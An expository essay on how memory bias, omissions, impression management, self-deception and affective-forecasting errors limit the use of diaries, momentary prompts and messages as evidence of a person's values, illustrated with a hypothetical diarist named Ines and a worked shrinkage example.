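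The average gap can also be small while some people's reports differ completely. In *Recall bias affects pain and depression assessment in multimorbidity*, 18 patients with an average age of 80 remembered two weeks of symptoms as slightly worse than they had reported at the time. The difference averaged 0.18 standard deviations and was larger for pain and fatigue. In *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss*, 48 adolescents reported suicidal thoughts when prompted, but 20 of them denied in a later survey having had any during the same period. Some may have forgotten, and others may have preferred not to say so again. Either way, a system with only the later survey would have missed those 20 adolescents' suicidal thoughts.

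### A spring break before, during and after

The study that bears most directly on value learning is *What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003), which gave students handheld computers to take on holiday. It recruited 46 students and had usable data from 41. The trips lasted eight days on average.

About two weeks before leaving, and again a few days before, the students predicted how strongly they would feel five pleasant emotions, such as joy and calm, and five unpleasant ones, such as guilt and worry. They also predicted their overall enjoyment and satisfaction. During the trip, the handheld computer beeped at seven random times a day, and the students answered the same questions about that moment. A few days after returning, and again about four weeks after the break, they answered from memory. A week after that, the researchers asked whether they would take the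 same vacation again, knowing what they now knew, on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes).

The students predicted and remembered both more pleasant and more unpleasant feelings than they reported during the trip. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people overlook the neutral stretches when they look forward or back. If a student answers 56 prompts in eight days, and rates their happiness 6 out of 6 at six of them and 3 at the other fifty, the average is about 3.3, but few people would rate a trip with six perfect moments that low.

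Students who had predicted, experienced or remembered a better trip were more inclined to repeat it, and the connection was weakest for predictions and strongest for memories. Wirtz and colleagues then used path analysis, which estimates how each measure relates to the outcome when the others are held constant. Only remembered experience still predicted the wish to go again. If two students remembered their trips equally fondly, knowing which of them had enjoyed the trip more at the time didn't reliably help predict who wanted to repeat it. Momentary reports were related to the wish mainly because they were related to the memories. Expectations also tended to influence the memories, beyond the effect of what had happened, much as Schwarz and Xu would expect.

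Random noise in the momentary reports probably doesn't explain the result, because each student's score averaged dozens of answers and was the most reliable of the three. There are better reasons for caution. With 41 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of momentary enjoyment. The memory questions and the final question are also similar, since both ask for a verdict on the whole trip, and the students answered them only about a week apart. The study also didn't require anyone to book a trip, and Wirtz and colleagues recommend measuring actual behaviour in future. In the cold-water experiment, people did choose between two real experiences, and their choice also went against the pain they reported moment by moment. According to Wirtz and colleagues, people kept to that choice even after the researchers had explained the difference between the trials.

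### Better at predicting choices, worse at describing feelings

It seems that a less accurate record of how an experience felt can better predict whether someone wants to repeat it. Ines's diary would be more useful to a travel company trying to sell her another holiday, and the prompts to a researcher studying how she felt in Florida. An advocate that acts on her values can't choose between the two records by asking which is more accurate, because each is more accurate about something different.

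In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a planner turns what a person wants into what they do, and memory would be part of the planner. If a student wants to enjoy each day of a trip but remembers a dull week fondly, they will book a similar trip by mistake, and a system that learns from bookings will treat the mistake as a preference. The system could correct for this if it knew that the student's goal was enjoyment at the time. But the student might also care about having seen Rome, or about a friendship that began on a delayed train.

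Wirtz and colleagues describe an earlier study of cyclists on a three-week tour of California. During the tour the cyclists complained of rain, exhaustion and unamusing companions, but their accounts afterwards were considerably rosier. According to an article by the Association for Psychological Science, the research team, led by Terence Mitchell, concluded that people may travel partly because they will enjoy looking forward to a trip and looking back on it for longer than they enjoy the trip itself. That would make the rosy memory one of the benefits of the tour. But Mitchell also warned that rosy memories may explain why people often seem to repeat past mistakes.

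Suppose one of the cyclists signs up again. She might have stayed at home if she had read her own complaints first, or she might have read them all and signed up anyway because she values achievement more than comfort. Her answers to the prompts wouldn't show this, because they recorded how she felt and not what she thought the day was worth. Pleasure belongs to hedonism, one of the ten values in Schwartz's list, so a log of enjoyment, however accurate, is direct evidence about only a small part of what people care about. Researchers could add prompts about whether an activity seems worthwhile, but the answers would be judgments as well as reports of feeling.

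### Entries that only look immediate

Momentary reports deserve trust only if people made them at the right moment. In *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003), researchers asked patients with chronic pain to record their pain at three set times a day for 21 days. Some patients received a paper diary in a binder with a device that logged each use, and the others received an electronic diary that time-stamped every entry.

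The patients with paper diaries handed in cards for 90% of the assigned times, but the device showed that they had written only 11% of the assigned entries within 15 minutes of the right time. They didn't open the binder on 32% of days, yet the cards for those days were more than 90% complete. Patients with the electronic diary made 94% of their entries on time. *Factors That Influence the Use of Electronic Diaries in Health Care*, a review of later research, mentions patients who complete their paper diaries in the car park before seeing the clinician.

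Three of the researchers had ties to invivodata, a company that supplies electronic diaries for clinical trials, as they disclosed in a companion report in the BMJ (2002). The electronic diary also had features designed to improve compliance, so the comparison involves more than paper against screens. But the gap between 90% and 11% doesn't depend on how well the electronic diary worked.

Ines has less reason to fake entries, because no clinician is waiting for her diary, but the date on an entry still may not be the day she wrote it. If she writes two weeks of entries in one evening, they will all reflect her mood that evening, and a system that treats them as separate observations will be too confident. If the diary is digital, the system can check when each entry was saved.

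### First answers

Even people who answer on time may answer differently at the start of a study than they do later. Researchers noticed decades ago that reports of symptoms and distress tend to decline when a survey is repeated, but they couldn't tell whether the early answers were too high or the later ones too low. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues tested which was true by having people start at different times.

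Their first experiment followed law graduates preparing for the bar examination. Most reported their mood every morning and evening for 44 days, starting five weeks before the exam. Morning anxiety fell by 0.47 standard deviations between the first day and the eighth, although it should have risen as the exam approached. Another group answered for the first time a week after the exam, when most were on holiday. Their morning anxiety was 0.84 standard deviations higher than that of graduates who had been answering for six weeks, and they reported more physical symptoms. Shrout and colleagues conclude that first answers are too high, since people on holiday had little obvious reason to be so anxious. They found little or no such effect for vigour in this experiment.

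The error can be large enough to mislead. In a second experiment, students' morning anxiety fell by 1.00 standard deviation from the day before an exam to the day after. Shrout and colleagues calculate that if the day before had been the students' first report, the drop would have appeared to be 1.56 standard deviations. If an assistant suggests evening walks on the day Ines installs it, and her reported anxiety then falls over the following week, the assistant could wrongly attribute the drop to the walks.

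*Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* examines seven studies that used momentary prompts and finds no consistent tendency for people's first reports to be higher than their later ones. Large online experiments have since found this bias again for negative moods and symptoms, so it probably exists but varies with the people and the questions. Discarding the first few days is an easy precaution in a log that runs for months, but a system that asks about someone's mood only once, on the day they sign up, has no later reports to use.

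### Missed prompts and rare activities

People also ignore prompts. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (Ahmadi, Shi and Banad, 2026) uses records from 79 students in Leiden. An earlier team had prompted them four times a day for two weeks at the start of the first COVID-19 lockdown, and 424 of the 4,372 scheduled prompts went completely unanswered. Ahmadi and colleagues note that the data can't show what the students would have reported at those moments.

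Unanswered prompts have little effect on an overall average. If the 90% that people answered average 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, the true average must be between 2.8 and 3.2. Unanswered prompts matter much more for something a person rarely does. At the spring-break rate of seven prompts in 13 hours, Ines would get about 54 prompts during her hundred hours of television and fewer than three during her five hours of painting. If she leaves her phone in another room because her hands are covered in paint, the log may contain nothing about painting.

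The problem grows as people tire of answering. In *Evaluating User Compliance in Mobile Health Apps*, a 90-day study of a digital sleep diary, participants' completion of morning entries fell from 98% to 31%. At that final rate, Ines's five hours of painting would yield less than one answered prompt. Many of the things people value most, such as visiting a parent or voting, take little time. A diary is better at capturing these because a diarist can write three pages about one afternoon, though the same selectivity makes it unreliable about the other afternoons.

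People also use rating scales differently. *Affect dynamics or response bias?* (2025) deals with extreme response style, a tendency to choose the ends of a scale whatever the question. If Ines's ratings swing between 1 and 5, she may have intense feelings or may dislike the middle of the scale. Comparing her ratings for painting with her ratings for other evenings removes some of this problem, unlike comparing her ratings with her neighbour's.

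### When asking changes the answer

Asking people how they feel can also change how they feel, an effect researchers call reactivity. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the persistent problems of recording emotions in daily life, along with fatigue and missing data. Someone who rates their loneliness four times a day may begin to notice it more, or may find some relief in reporting it. In both cases the answers could accurately describe how the person feels while keeping the log, but they might not show how the person would feel without it.

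Shrout and colleagues tested for reactivity by also asking roommates to report on the students. If the first questionnaire had made students more anxious, or if repeated answering had calmed them, the change should have been in the students themselves. But the roommates' reports about them started high and then declined in the same way. This counts against reactivity as the cause of the high first answers, though Shrout and colleagues call the test preliminary. The test also doesn't rule out slower changes. A person who answers questions about their job every day for a year may come to see the job differently, and it would be hard to tell whether the app had distorted their values or helped them discover those values.

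### Photographs as a memory aid

An automatic camera avoids both faked entries and missed prompts, at least while the person wears it. It could also improve the diary by helping its writer remember. *Pixel Memories* (Elagroudy, Rzayev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 people over a month. They wore a camera on their chests that took a photograph every 30 seconds. On some days but not others, they watched a summary of the previous day that was less than a minute long.

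Once a week, each participant listed as many events as they could remember and said when each had happened. They then viewed all their photographs from the week, about 7,000, on six large screens and picked one to represent each event. Software compared each remembered time with the time of the chosen photograph, so the researchers never had to see the pictures.

The summaries didn't help people remember more events or date them more accurately, though the evidence is weak because there were so few participants. The results were about 2.5 times as likely if the summaries had no effect on the number of events remembered as if they had one. For dating accuracy, the ratio was about 1.7. The software chose pictures by features such as faces and the amount of detail, and only about half of the events people remembered were related to the pictures it chose. A better selection might help, but making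 it would require some idea of what mattered to the wearer, which is what a value-learning system is meant to find out.

Participants overestimated the accuracy of their memories for 75% of events, partly because the standard was strict. Someone who placed a lunch between one and two o'clock was only half right if the photograph was from ten past two. Still, their average confidence was higher for correct times (76 out of 100) than for wrong ones (57). A system could therefore give more weight to memories that a person feels sure of, without assuming they are as accurate as the person thinks.

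Gaps in a photo log can also damage a correct memory. Elagroudy and colleagues cite an experiment in which eyewitnesses changed true testimony because the logs from their chest cameras had no pictures to support it. If an assistant told Ines that it had no record of her painting in April, she might likewise conclude that she hadn't painted.

Seven of the 11 participants preferred the wall of photographs for looking back over their week, and none chose the summaries. One participant hadn't noticed how much time she was wasting on social media until she saw how many rows of pictures it filled. The photographs showed her how much time she had spent, which people tend not to remember, but she decided for herself that the time was wasted.

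## What do people leave out or adjust for an audience?

Someone with a perfect memory could still keep a misleading diary. Suppose Ines phones her sister every Sunday and would do almost anything for her, but never writes about her because there is nothing to report. People often omit what is settled, dull or shameful. If Ines writes to her manager that she loves a challenge, and to a friend the same night that she is worn out, she may be adjusting her words to suit the reader, which psychologists call impression management. If she writes in a locked notebook that she is patient, and everyone who works with her would disagree, the cause may be self-deception.

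A second record can sometimes supply what the first left out, and comparing what a person writes to different readers can show where they tried to control how they came across. Neither helps much with self-deception, because the person gives every reader the same account.

### What people keep diaries for

Diarists occasionally state why they keep a diary. Goloviznina, Sergeev and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Why We Write Diaries?*, searched for such statements in 38,332 entries that 247 people wrote in Russian between 1922 and 1929. Language models and a keyword search picked out 460 candidates, and human annotators agreed that 170 of them stated a purpose. One of the models sorted the purposes it had found into 13 groups. These included preserving memories for oneself or for later readers, releasing feelings, examining oneself, recording the day's routine and relieving boredom.

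The diarists over 60 mentioned only preserving memories, while those under 17 tended to mention self-analysis. Women gave emotional release as a reason more often than men did. These comparisons are tentative because they rest on 109 stated purposes, only 42 of them from women.

Goloviznina and colleagues didn't test whether a diarist's purpose changes what goes into the diary, but it probably does. Someone who writes to release feelings will probably write about frustrations, as in the last row of the earlier table of ten diary entries, while someone who keeps a daily record will write about whatever filled the day. A sentence about why the person keeps the diary could therefore be more useful to a system than dozens of ordinary entries, because it helps the system choose between the rows, but the search found such a sentence in only about 225 entries.

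Diaries can also change or disappear after they are written. Men wrote 32,371 of the Russian entries and women wrote 5,961. Experts told the researchers that women had less time to write and that they destroyed their diaries. Goloviznina and colleagues add that the author, a publisher or an archivist may have edited the surviving text, and that some diarists may have wanted to distort events.

### Settled, dull or shameful

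Omissions are hard to study because a researcher needs another source to know what is missing. Panger (2017), in *Emotion in Social Media*, used experience sampling as that source. For a week, 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users reported their feelings when prompted, and they also rated the emotions in their own recent posts.

People seem to leave out the dull parts. Their posts on both services expressed less boredom, tiredness and calm than they felt in daily life. Yet calm was the emotion they reported most strongly from day to day. A system that learned only from the posts would underestimate how calm these people's lives were and could easily miss that they wanted calm lives.

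The evidence on shame is less clear. Panger predicted that posts would contain less shame, envy, dissatisfaction and unhappiness than daily life, but the data mostly didn't support this. Facebook posts showed at most slightly less envy, and tweets showed more dissatisfaction and unhappiness. Shame and envy were rare in both sources, which makes a difference hard to detect. The researcher also read people's answers to the prompts, so they may have kept the same things out of both.

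Omission seems to be a smaller problem when someone else chooses when a person reports. Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021), in *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*, checked what 228 students were doing when they missed a prompt to report. The students wore the Electronically Activated Recorder, a device that records short clips of sound throughout the day. The study examined 46 features of the recordings, such as what the students were doing, and found that very few were related to missed prompts. This is reassuring about averages among healthy students, but less so about an activity as rare as Ines's painting.

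### Posts compared with feelings

Posts written for an audience still carry some information about the writer. In Panger's data, the correlation between how positive people's posts were and how positive they felt over the same days was 0.44 on Facebook and 0.47 on Twitter. Posts reflected some feelings much better than others. After Panger adjusted for people's general habits in using the rating scales, the correlation was 0.62 for loneliness on both services, but below 0.2 for anger.

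The results also differed by service, with Facebook posts more positive than their writers' daily lives and tweets more negative. Facebook posts were a poorer guide to negative feelings when the writers tended to adapt their behaviour to those around them or worry about what they posted. Twitter showed little of this pattern, and tweets were a better guide when the writers were depressed, neurotic or introverted. Panger tested 26 characteristics in several ways each, so some of these results are probably due to chance. But if the general pattern holds, a system would need data on how much a writer cares about appearances before it could estimate how well a cheerful post reflects their feelings.

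Some information is lost when posts are analyzed rather than when they are written. When Panger replaced people's ratings of their own posts with a program that counts emotional words, the connection with daily feelings disappeared. In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) also found that word counts didn't track how people felt, across four experience-sampling studies of young adults on Facebook. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did consistently better.

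### One person, several profiles

Feelings are only indirect evidence of values. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) offers a more direct test by measuring whether people express different values to different readers in private messages. Eighteen people, most of them young and all with some university education, contributed 79 chat logs, each covering one relationship with a person or a group.

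The software split each log wherever it went silent for two hours, which produced 5,869 conversations. A language model then rated the participant's side of each conversation for the ten Schwartz values, from 1 (acting against the value) to 5 (expressing it strongly). The scale included a "no data" option so that a value's absence from a conversation wouldn't count as a lack of concern for it.

To test whether the value ratings differed between relationships, the researchers set aside some conversations from each log and averaged the ratings of the rest into a profile for each relationship. Using only the ratings, they then assigned each held-out conversation to the relationship with the most similar profile. They were correct 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, and accuracy was above chance for 16 of the 18 people. The ratings did differ between relationships, but too weakly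 to identify the right one for most conversations.

It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from people adjusting to their readers. One participant scored high on achievement in a group devoted to speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible). He explained that this was what the group talked about. Another participant led one student project and was an ordinary member of a second. His messages expressed more power and less benevolence in the project he led. Both men might have written the same things to any reader, given the same topic or role.

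The second test compared the profiles with the participants' own views. Before seeing any results, participants rated up to ten statements of the form "I show more achievement toward my adviser than toward my friends". Leaving out neutral answers, they chose the same direction as the system 71.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the system had picked the statements from the largest differences it had found for each person. Koo and colleagues argue that people can't judge small differences in their own behaviour, so a disagreement about one would be impossible to interpret. That is a fair reason, but agreement would probably be lower for differences chosen at random.

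The logs also had large gaps. The model found evidence about self-direction, stimulation and conformity in over 94% of conversations, but about tradition in only 18% and universalism in 21%. Some of the most important exchanges never reached the logs, as with one man who texted his friends but phoned his father about important matters.

### Which profile should a system believe?

Koo and colleagues consider no profile more authentic than another, and they warn against treating what people express as a noisy measurement of some underlying trait. This approach works well for a self-reflection tool, because users can decide what to make of the differences between profiles. Krier's personal advocate, however, would have to act on some account of what the person values, even when the profiles differ.

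Averaging the profiles is arbitrary. For example, Ines's messages might score 4.5 for achievement across 200 conversations with her manager, 3.0 across 60 with friends and 2.5 across 40 with her sister. The average over conversations is 3.9, and the average over relationships is 3.3. The first is higher because she messages her manager most, and it gives her sister little weight because they mostly talk by phone.

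A system could instead consider how easy each message was to write to its reader. Suppose 90% of people who care a lot about their free time complain to friends about working late, as do 60% of those who don't care much. A complaint to a friend is 1.5 times as likely from someone who cares a lot. If the figures for complaining to a manager are 20% and 2%, the ratio is 10. On these invented numbers, one complaint to a manager is stronger evidence than five complaints to friends (1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6). A message that pleases its reader is weak evidence of what the writer values, but it isn't evidence of insincerity, since Ines may really love a challenge when she tells her manager she does.

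One participant in the study thought that the values in her profiles that stayed the same across relationships described her, and that the ones that varied described how she treated different people. Her reading fits the definition of a value as something important across many situations. But a person can also put on the same performance for everyone. Someone who is polite to all their correspondents out of anxiety would score high on conformity in every profile.

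A person may also endorse a difference between their profiles. Koo and colleagues begin with a woman who argues for her own judgment with a colleague but defers to her mother on the same question. After thinking it over, she might want to do exactly that. In that case, a system that averaged the two profiles would get both relationships wrong. It should learn that respect takes priority with her mother. The names of the values can also mislead. A participant whose close friendship was based on teasing linked his rising benevolence score to growing formality, and said the friendship would be better with less of it.

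### Self-descriptions compared with recorded sound

If Ines is wrong about herself, she may give the same wrong account to her manager, her sister and her notebook. To detect this, a system needs evidence other than her own descriptions. Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), asked 79 people how much they did each of 20 everyday things compared with the average person. The participants then wore the sound recorder for four days. It ran for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes and collected about 300 usable clips per person.

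People's self-ratings had an average correlation of 0.26 with what the recorder picked up, and so did ratings by their friends and family. People were good judges of how much television they watched (0.55), but their ratings of how much they talked one-on-one were almost unrelated to the recordings (−0.06). Friends and family judged that better (0.25). People had some idea how much they argued, but their friends and family did not.

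Some of this error has causes other than self-deception. Four days is a short sample, and to compare yourself with the average person you have to know what the average person does. People also overlook their own habits. Vazire and Mehl cite a laboratory study whose participants knew whether they had told a joke but not whether they had interrupted anyone. But their article also reviews evidence that people's views of themselves are biased by motives such as wanting to think well of themselves and to confirm what they already believe.

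If motives were the main cause, people should be worst at judging the traits they most want to have. Jessie Sun and Simine Vazire's *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* partly supports this idea. In their study, 248 people rated their own behaviour four times a day for a week, and observers rated the same moments from audio recordings. People could tell when they were being more or less outgoing or conscientious, but the evidence was weaker for agreeableness. However, most people also want to be conscientious, and they judged that fairly well. Observers may also have missed kind gestures or contemptuous looks because they had only audio, which could partly explain the weaker evidence for agreeableness.

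Agreeableness is close to what Schwartz calls benevolence, so a system should be careful with diary entries such as "I was patient with the trainee today". Recordings could help, because some kindness can be heard. Bollich (2015) found that people differ in how often they express things like sympathy and gratitude in daily life, and that these differences are about as stable as differences in their use of prepositions and articles.

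People's flattering mistakes about themselves can also show what they value. If Ines wrongly believes that she is patient, her diary is poor evidence of how she treats the trainee, but it suggests that she cares about being patient.

### When software is the reader

People seem to get used to a device that only records them. The participants in Vazire and Mehl's study rated its effect on their behaviour at 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they mentioned it in fewer than 3% of their recorded conversations. They could erase any clip before the researchers heard it, but erased almost none. *Cross-species conversations*, a paper on how people talk to their pets, cites evidence that wearers stop feeling self-conscious within two hours. But Vazire and Mehl's participants reported wearing the recorder for only 72% of their waking time, and what they did the rest of the time is unknown. Other people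 are also an audience. In *Collecting Self-reported Physical Activity and Posture Data Using Audio-based Ecological Momentary Assessment*, 13 of 15 participants had concerns about answering prompts aloud in company.

Being assessed by a machine has a clearer effect on how people describe themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs or university places. In one, 513 people imagined that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those expecting the AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They also believed more strongly that their assessor would favour analytical qualities, which partly explained the difference. In another study, people expecting an AI described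 themselves as more analytical than people who expected no assessment, so expecting the AI apparently changed how they would usually describe themselves.

Correcting for these modest shifts would require knowing what each person thinks the software rewards, and people can be wrong about this. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) show that people who misjudge how an algorithm weighs features put too much effort into some and too little into others. If one user of a diary app thinks it rewards ambition and another thinks it rewards contentment, they could describe the same week in opposite ways.

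People may also want to influence what the machine becomes. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which people played a bargaining game more fairly after learning that their choices would train an AI. The lead researcher, Lauren Treiman, thinks they wanted the AI to be fair, but they may only have wanted to look fair, and their choices alone can't show which motive they had. If Treiman is right, their choices became a worse guide to how they normally bargain but perhaps a better guide to what they endorse. Ines might likewise change what she wrote in her diary if she knew it would train her assistant. The diary would then be partly a set of instructions, which is closer to the kind of evidence that Jeon and colleagues had in mind.

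A private diary differs from a job application or a bargaining game because Ines isn't competing for anything when she writes. She might tell a program things she would never tell a colleague, but she might also hold back if she didn't trust whoever ran it. During Koo and colleagues' pilot sessions, several people admitted withholding chats they found too sensitive, even though they knew the researchers wouldn't keep the text.

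The chats that people did share had one advantage, because people wrote them before they knew that software would search them for values. That advantage doesn't last once someone has seen the results. One participant learned that she scored low on self-direction with her parents, partly because she apologised so often. She said that the next time she wrote to them, she might check whether she had used the word "apologize" again.

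## Do people like what they wrote that they wanted?

An honest, complete and private diary entry can still be wrong about the future. Suppose Ines writes that she wants to move to a flat with a spare room to paint in. She is reporting how she feels, but she is also predicting that having the room will be good. If she moves and keeps writing, her diary will contain both the prediction and the outcome.

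Gilbert and Wilson (2000) named failed forecasts of this kind in *Miswanting*. World Wide Words' *Miswanting* defines the term as mistakenly believing that getting something will make you happy. Some wants involve no such belief. A man who wants to nurse his dying father doesn't expect to enjoy it, so a system would be wrong to infer from his misery that the want was a mistake.

### Why people miswant

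Wilson and Gilbert (2003) divide a forecast of a feeling into four parts: whether it will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how strong they will be and how long they will last. People usually get the first part right, so Ines is unlikely to hate the spare room. The typical error is to overestimate the feeling's strength and duration, which psychologists call the impact bias.

One cause is that people focus on the event and forget the circumstances around it. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call this focalism and describe it as overestimating how much we will think about the event after it happens. Ines pictures the new flat's spare room but not the longer commute.

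People also underestimate how quickly they will adapt. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) gives the example of judging how happy a blind person is. People tend to imagine becoming blind, but the person may have been blind for decades. Ines may likewise be imagining the day she gets the keys.

A third cause is that people expect to feel later as they feel now. Shoppers who have just eaten, for example, misjudge what they will want later. If Ines writes about the flat only on Sunday evenings, when she is dreading the office, she may mainly want to avoid work. A long record lets a system check whether she still wants the flat on other days and in other moods.

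### A housing lottery and an election

*Location, Location, Location* (Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) tested such forecasts with a university housing lottery. Students predicted how happy they would be in different dormitories and later reported how happy they were in the ones they got. The lottery assigned places at random, so happier students couldn't have chosen the better dormitories. The students expected their happiness to depend heavily on the draw, but those in desirable and undesirable dormitories were about equally happy. In making their predictions, the students had focused on how the dormitories differed, such as in location, and paid too little attention to the social life that all of them offered.

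Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, put the error in the two housing studies at 1.01 and 1.00 standard deviations, which is large. But they argue that much of the error in this kind of research comes from the questions. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general". Later they ask how happy people feel in general, without mentioning the event. People may think the first question is about how they will feel when they think of the event, and the second is about their lives.

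Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students around the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the election, supporters of both candidates predicted how happy they would be if Obama won. They gave almost identical predictions whether they were asked about their general happiness or their happiness about the result. One to three days after the election, half the students rated their general happiness, and both camps had overestimated the effect. McCain's supporters were much less unhappy than they had predicted (by 1.44 standard deviations). The other half rated how they felt about Obama's victory. Among them, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

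Predictions correlated at 0.89 with feelings about the result, but at only 0.30 with general happiness. The higher correlation is partly due to people knowing which candidate they supported. In a follow-up, at least three quarters of the students who read the general question said they thought it was about the election.

Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 studies with 9,870 participants. People overestimated their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about their general happiness after a delay. Levine and colleagues put the housing studies in this group. The error was 0.37 standard deviations when researchers asked about the event itself after a delay, and about zero when they asked about it immediately.

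Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others, miscoded some, and combined experiments designed to produce opposite effects. Their recalculation gave 0.53 for delayed questions about the event and 0.50 for immediate ones, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. In one disputed study, by Wirtz and colleagues, students predicted both more pleasant and more unpleasant feelings than they reported during their spring-break trip. Wilson and Gilbert counted both as overestimates. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, objected that this treats the trip as a good event for one set of feelings and a bad event for the other, which Wilson and Gilbert did for no other study.

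The two sides also disagreed about what counts as "immediate". Levine and colleagues had people predict how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death. The average prediction was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who answered straight away reported an average of 4.33, which was not a statistically reliable difference in this sample. After a neutral two-minute video, the average was 2.93. This supports counting even a short delay as a delay, but it also shows how soon a feeling can become weaker than predicted.

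Both sides accept that people overestimate how long an event will affect them and how much it will change their general mood. They disagree about how well people predict the strength of their feelings at moments when the event is on their mind. For Ines, the first error probably matters more. Suppose she is right that an hour of painting in the spare room will feel 20 points better, on a scale of 100, than an hour of television. If she paints instead of watching television for five of her 112 waking hours a week, her weekly average rises by less than one point. An advocate deciding how much of Ines's salary to spend on rent needs to know whether she wants those five hours for their own sake or expects the room to transform her life.

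### Small average errors, large personal ones

A 2024 review, *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, calls it "too simple" to conclude that people generally mispredict how intense their emotions will be, because studies have also found underestimates and accurate forecasts.

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, asked 209 people each evening how they expected to feel the next day, then asked them nine times during that day how they felt. On a 100-point scale, people overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6. They also tended to know which days would be better than others. But when someone forecast a day 10 points more positive than their usual, it was on average only 2.6 points more positive. Some of this gap is noise in the ratings. Even so, a system that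 treated every excited entry as an accurate forecast would greatly overestimate how much Ines's feelings vary from day to day.

In a second study, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to each morning and rated it that evening. They expected it to be slightly worse than it was, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Moeck and colleagues conclude that people forecast everyday feelings reasonably well. But these events were familiar and less than a day away, so the finding may not apply to something like a new flat.

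An average error close to zero can hide large individual errors. Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, had 73 people in Germany predict how much they would enjoy their meals over the next two weeks, then rate the meals as they finished them, 2,898 in total. The average forecast was 79.9 out of 100 and the average experience 80.8. But 30 people had been too optimistic and 43 too pessimistic, and their errors had a standard deviation of almost 17 points. Correcting every forecast by the average error would have changed each by at most a point, when many people needed a much larger correction.

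The direction of the error also depends on what people want. *Foreseeing versus feeling* (Yang, Conner and Sheeran, 2025) followed 857 people and found that they generally underestimated how good healthy behaviours would make them feel. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2022) compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years' time with what they later reported. Buyers who had moved mainly to own a home overestimated the lasting gain, and the error came from those with extrinsic life goals, such as money and status. So a person's values can help predict how wrong their forecasts will be. A system that discounted every want by the same amount would undervalue healthy behaviours even more than people already do.

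### Learning one person's typical error

A single survey of Ines's wishes can't reveal whether she tends to be too hopeful. A long record can, because it may contain many pairs of a forecast and an outcome. With only two or three pairs, her average error could easily be luck, so a sensible system would start from the average error for people in general and move towards her own as pairs accumulate. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The usual formula is:

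estimated error = *m* + *n*/(*n* + *k*) × (*e* − *m*)

Here *m* is the average error in the population, *e* is Ines's average error so far, and *n* is the number of pairs. The constant *k* is the variance in one person's errors from one occasion to the next, divided by the variance in typical error between people. If each person's errors vary a lot, *k* is large and the system needs more pairs before it relies on Ines's record.

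Suppose people overestimate their enjoyment by 5 points out of 100 on average. People's average errors have a standard deviation of 10, and each person's errors vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 20, so *k* = 400/100 = 4. Ines has so far overestimated by 25 points on average, and she now writes that she expects to rate her enjoyment of a pottery course at 80.

| Pairs in her record | Weight on her own average | Estimated overestimate | Corrected forecast |
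|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 75 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 11.7 | 68.3 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 20 | 60 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 23 | 57 |

Even with 36 pairs, the outcome of one course could easily be 20 points away from the corrected forecast, so the method improves a series of decisions more than any single one.

The value of *k* matters a good deal. Based on the spreads in Villinger and colleagues' data, *k* would be about 0.5, which would give two pairs a weight of 0.8. But each participant made only one forecast, so someone who was gloomy that day looks the same as a habitual pessimist. *k* is probably higher for a varied diary, but nobody seems to have measured it.

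The record also has to contain the outcomes. If the pottery course goes well and becomes routine, Ines may stop mentioning it, while a bad course might fill three pages. The system would then overestimate how often she is disappointed. It would also have to decide what counts as the outcome. Moeck and colleagues' participants forecast their negative feelings for the week ahead, and their forecasts were 16 points higher than their answers to prompts but only 8 points higher than their summary at the end of the week.

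A subtler problem is that people mostly pursue the wants they are most hopeful about. Suppose Ines would enjoy pottery and Italian equally, and her forecasts of how much she will enjoy each are right on average but vary by chance. If she signs up for whichever she expects to enjoy more that week, she will usually be a little disappointed, even though she isn't too hopeful in general. A system that learns from these courses to lower her forecasts will make a reasonable correction for the next course she is about to book, but one that is too large for the many things she mentioned once and never tried.

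If the record is complete enough, it can help Ines as well as the system. In experiments involving a Super Bowl defeat, a presidential election and other events, people remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they were, because they inferred them from how they now felt. This makes it hard to learn from a mistake. People learned more when researchers reminded them of their actual predictions. Ines's January entry won't change with her feelings, so rereading it can remind her of what she thought at the time.

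### Predicting how much one will change

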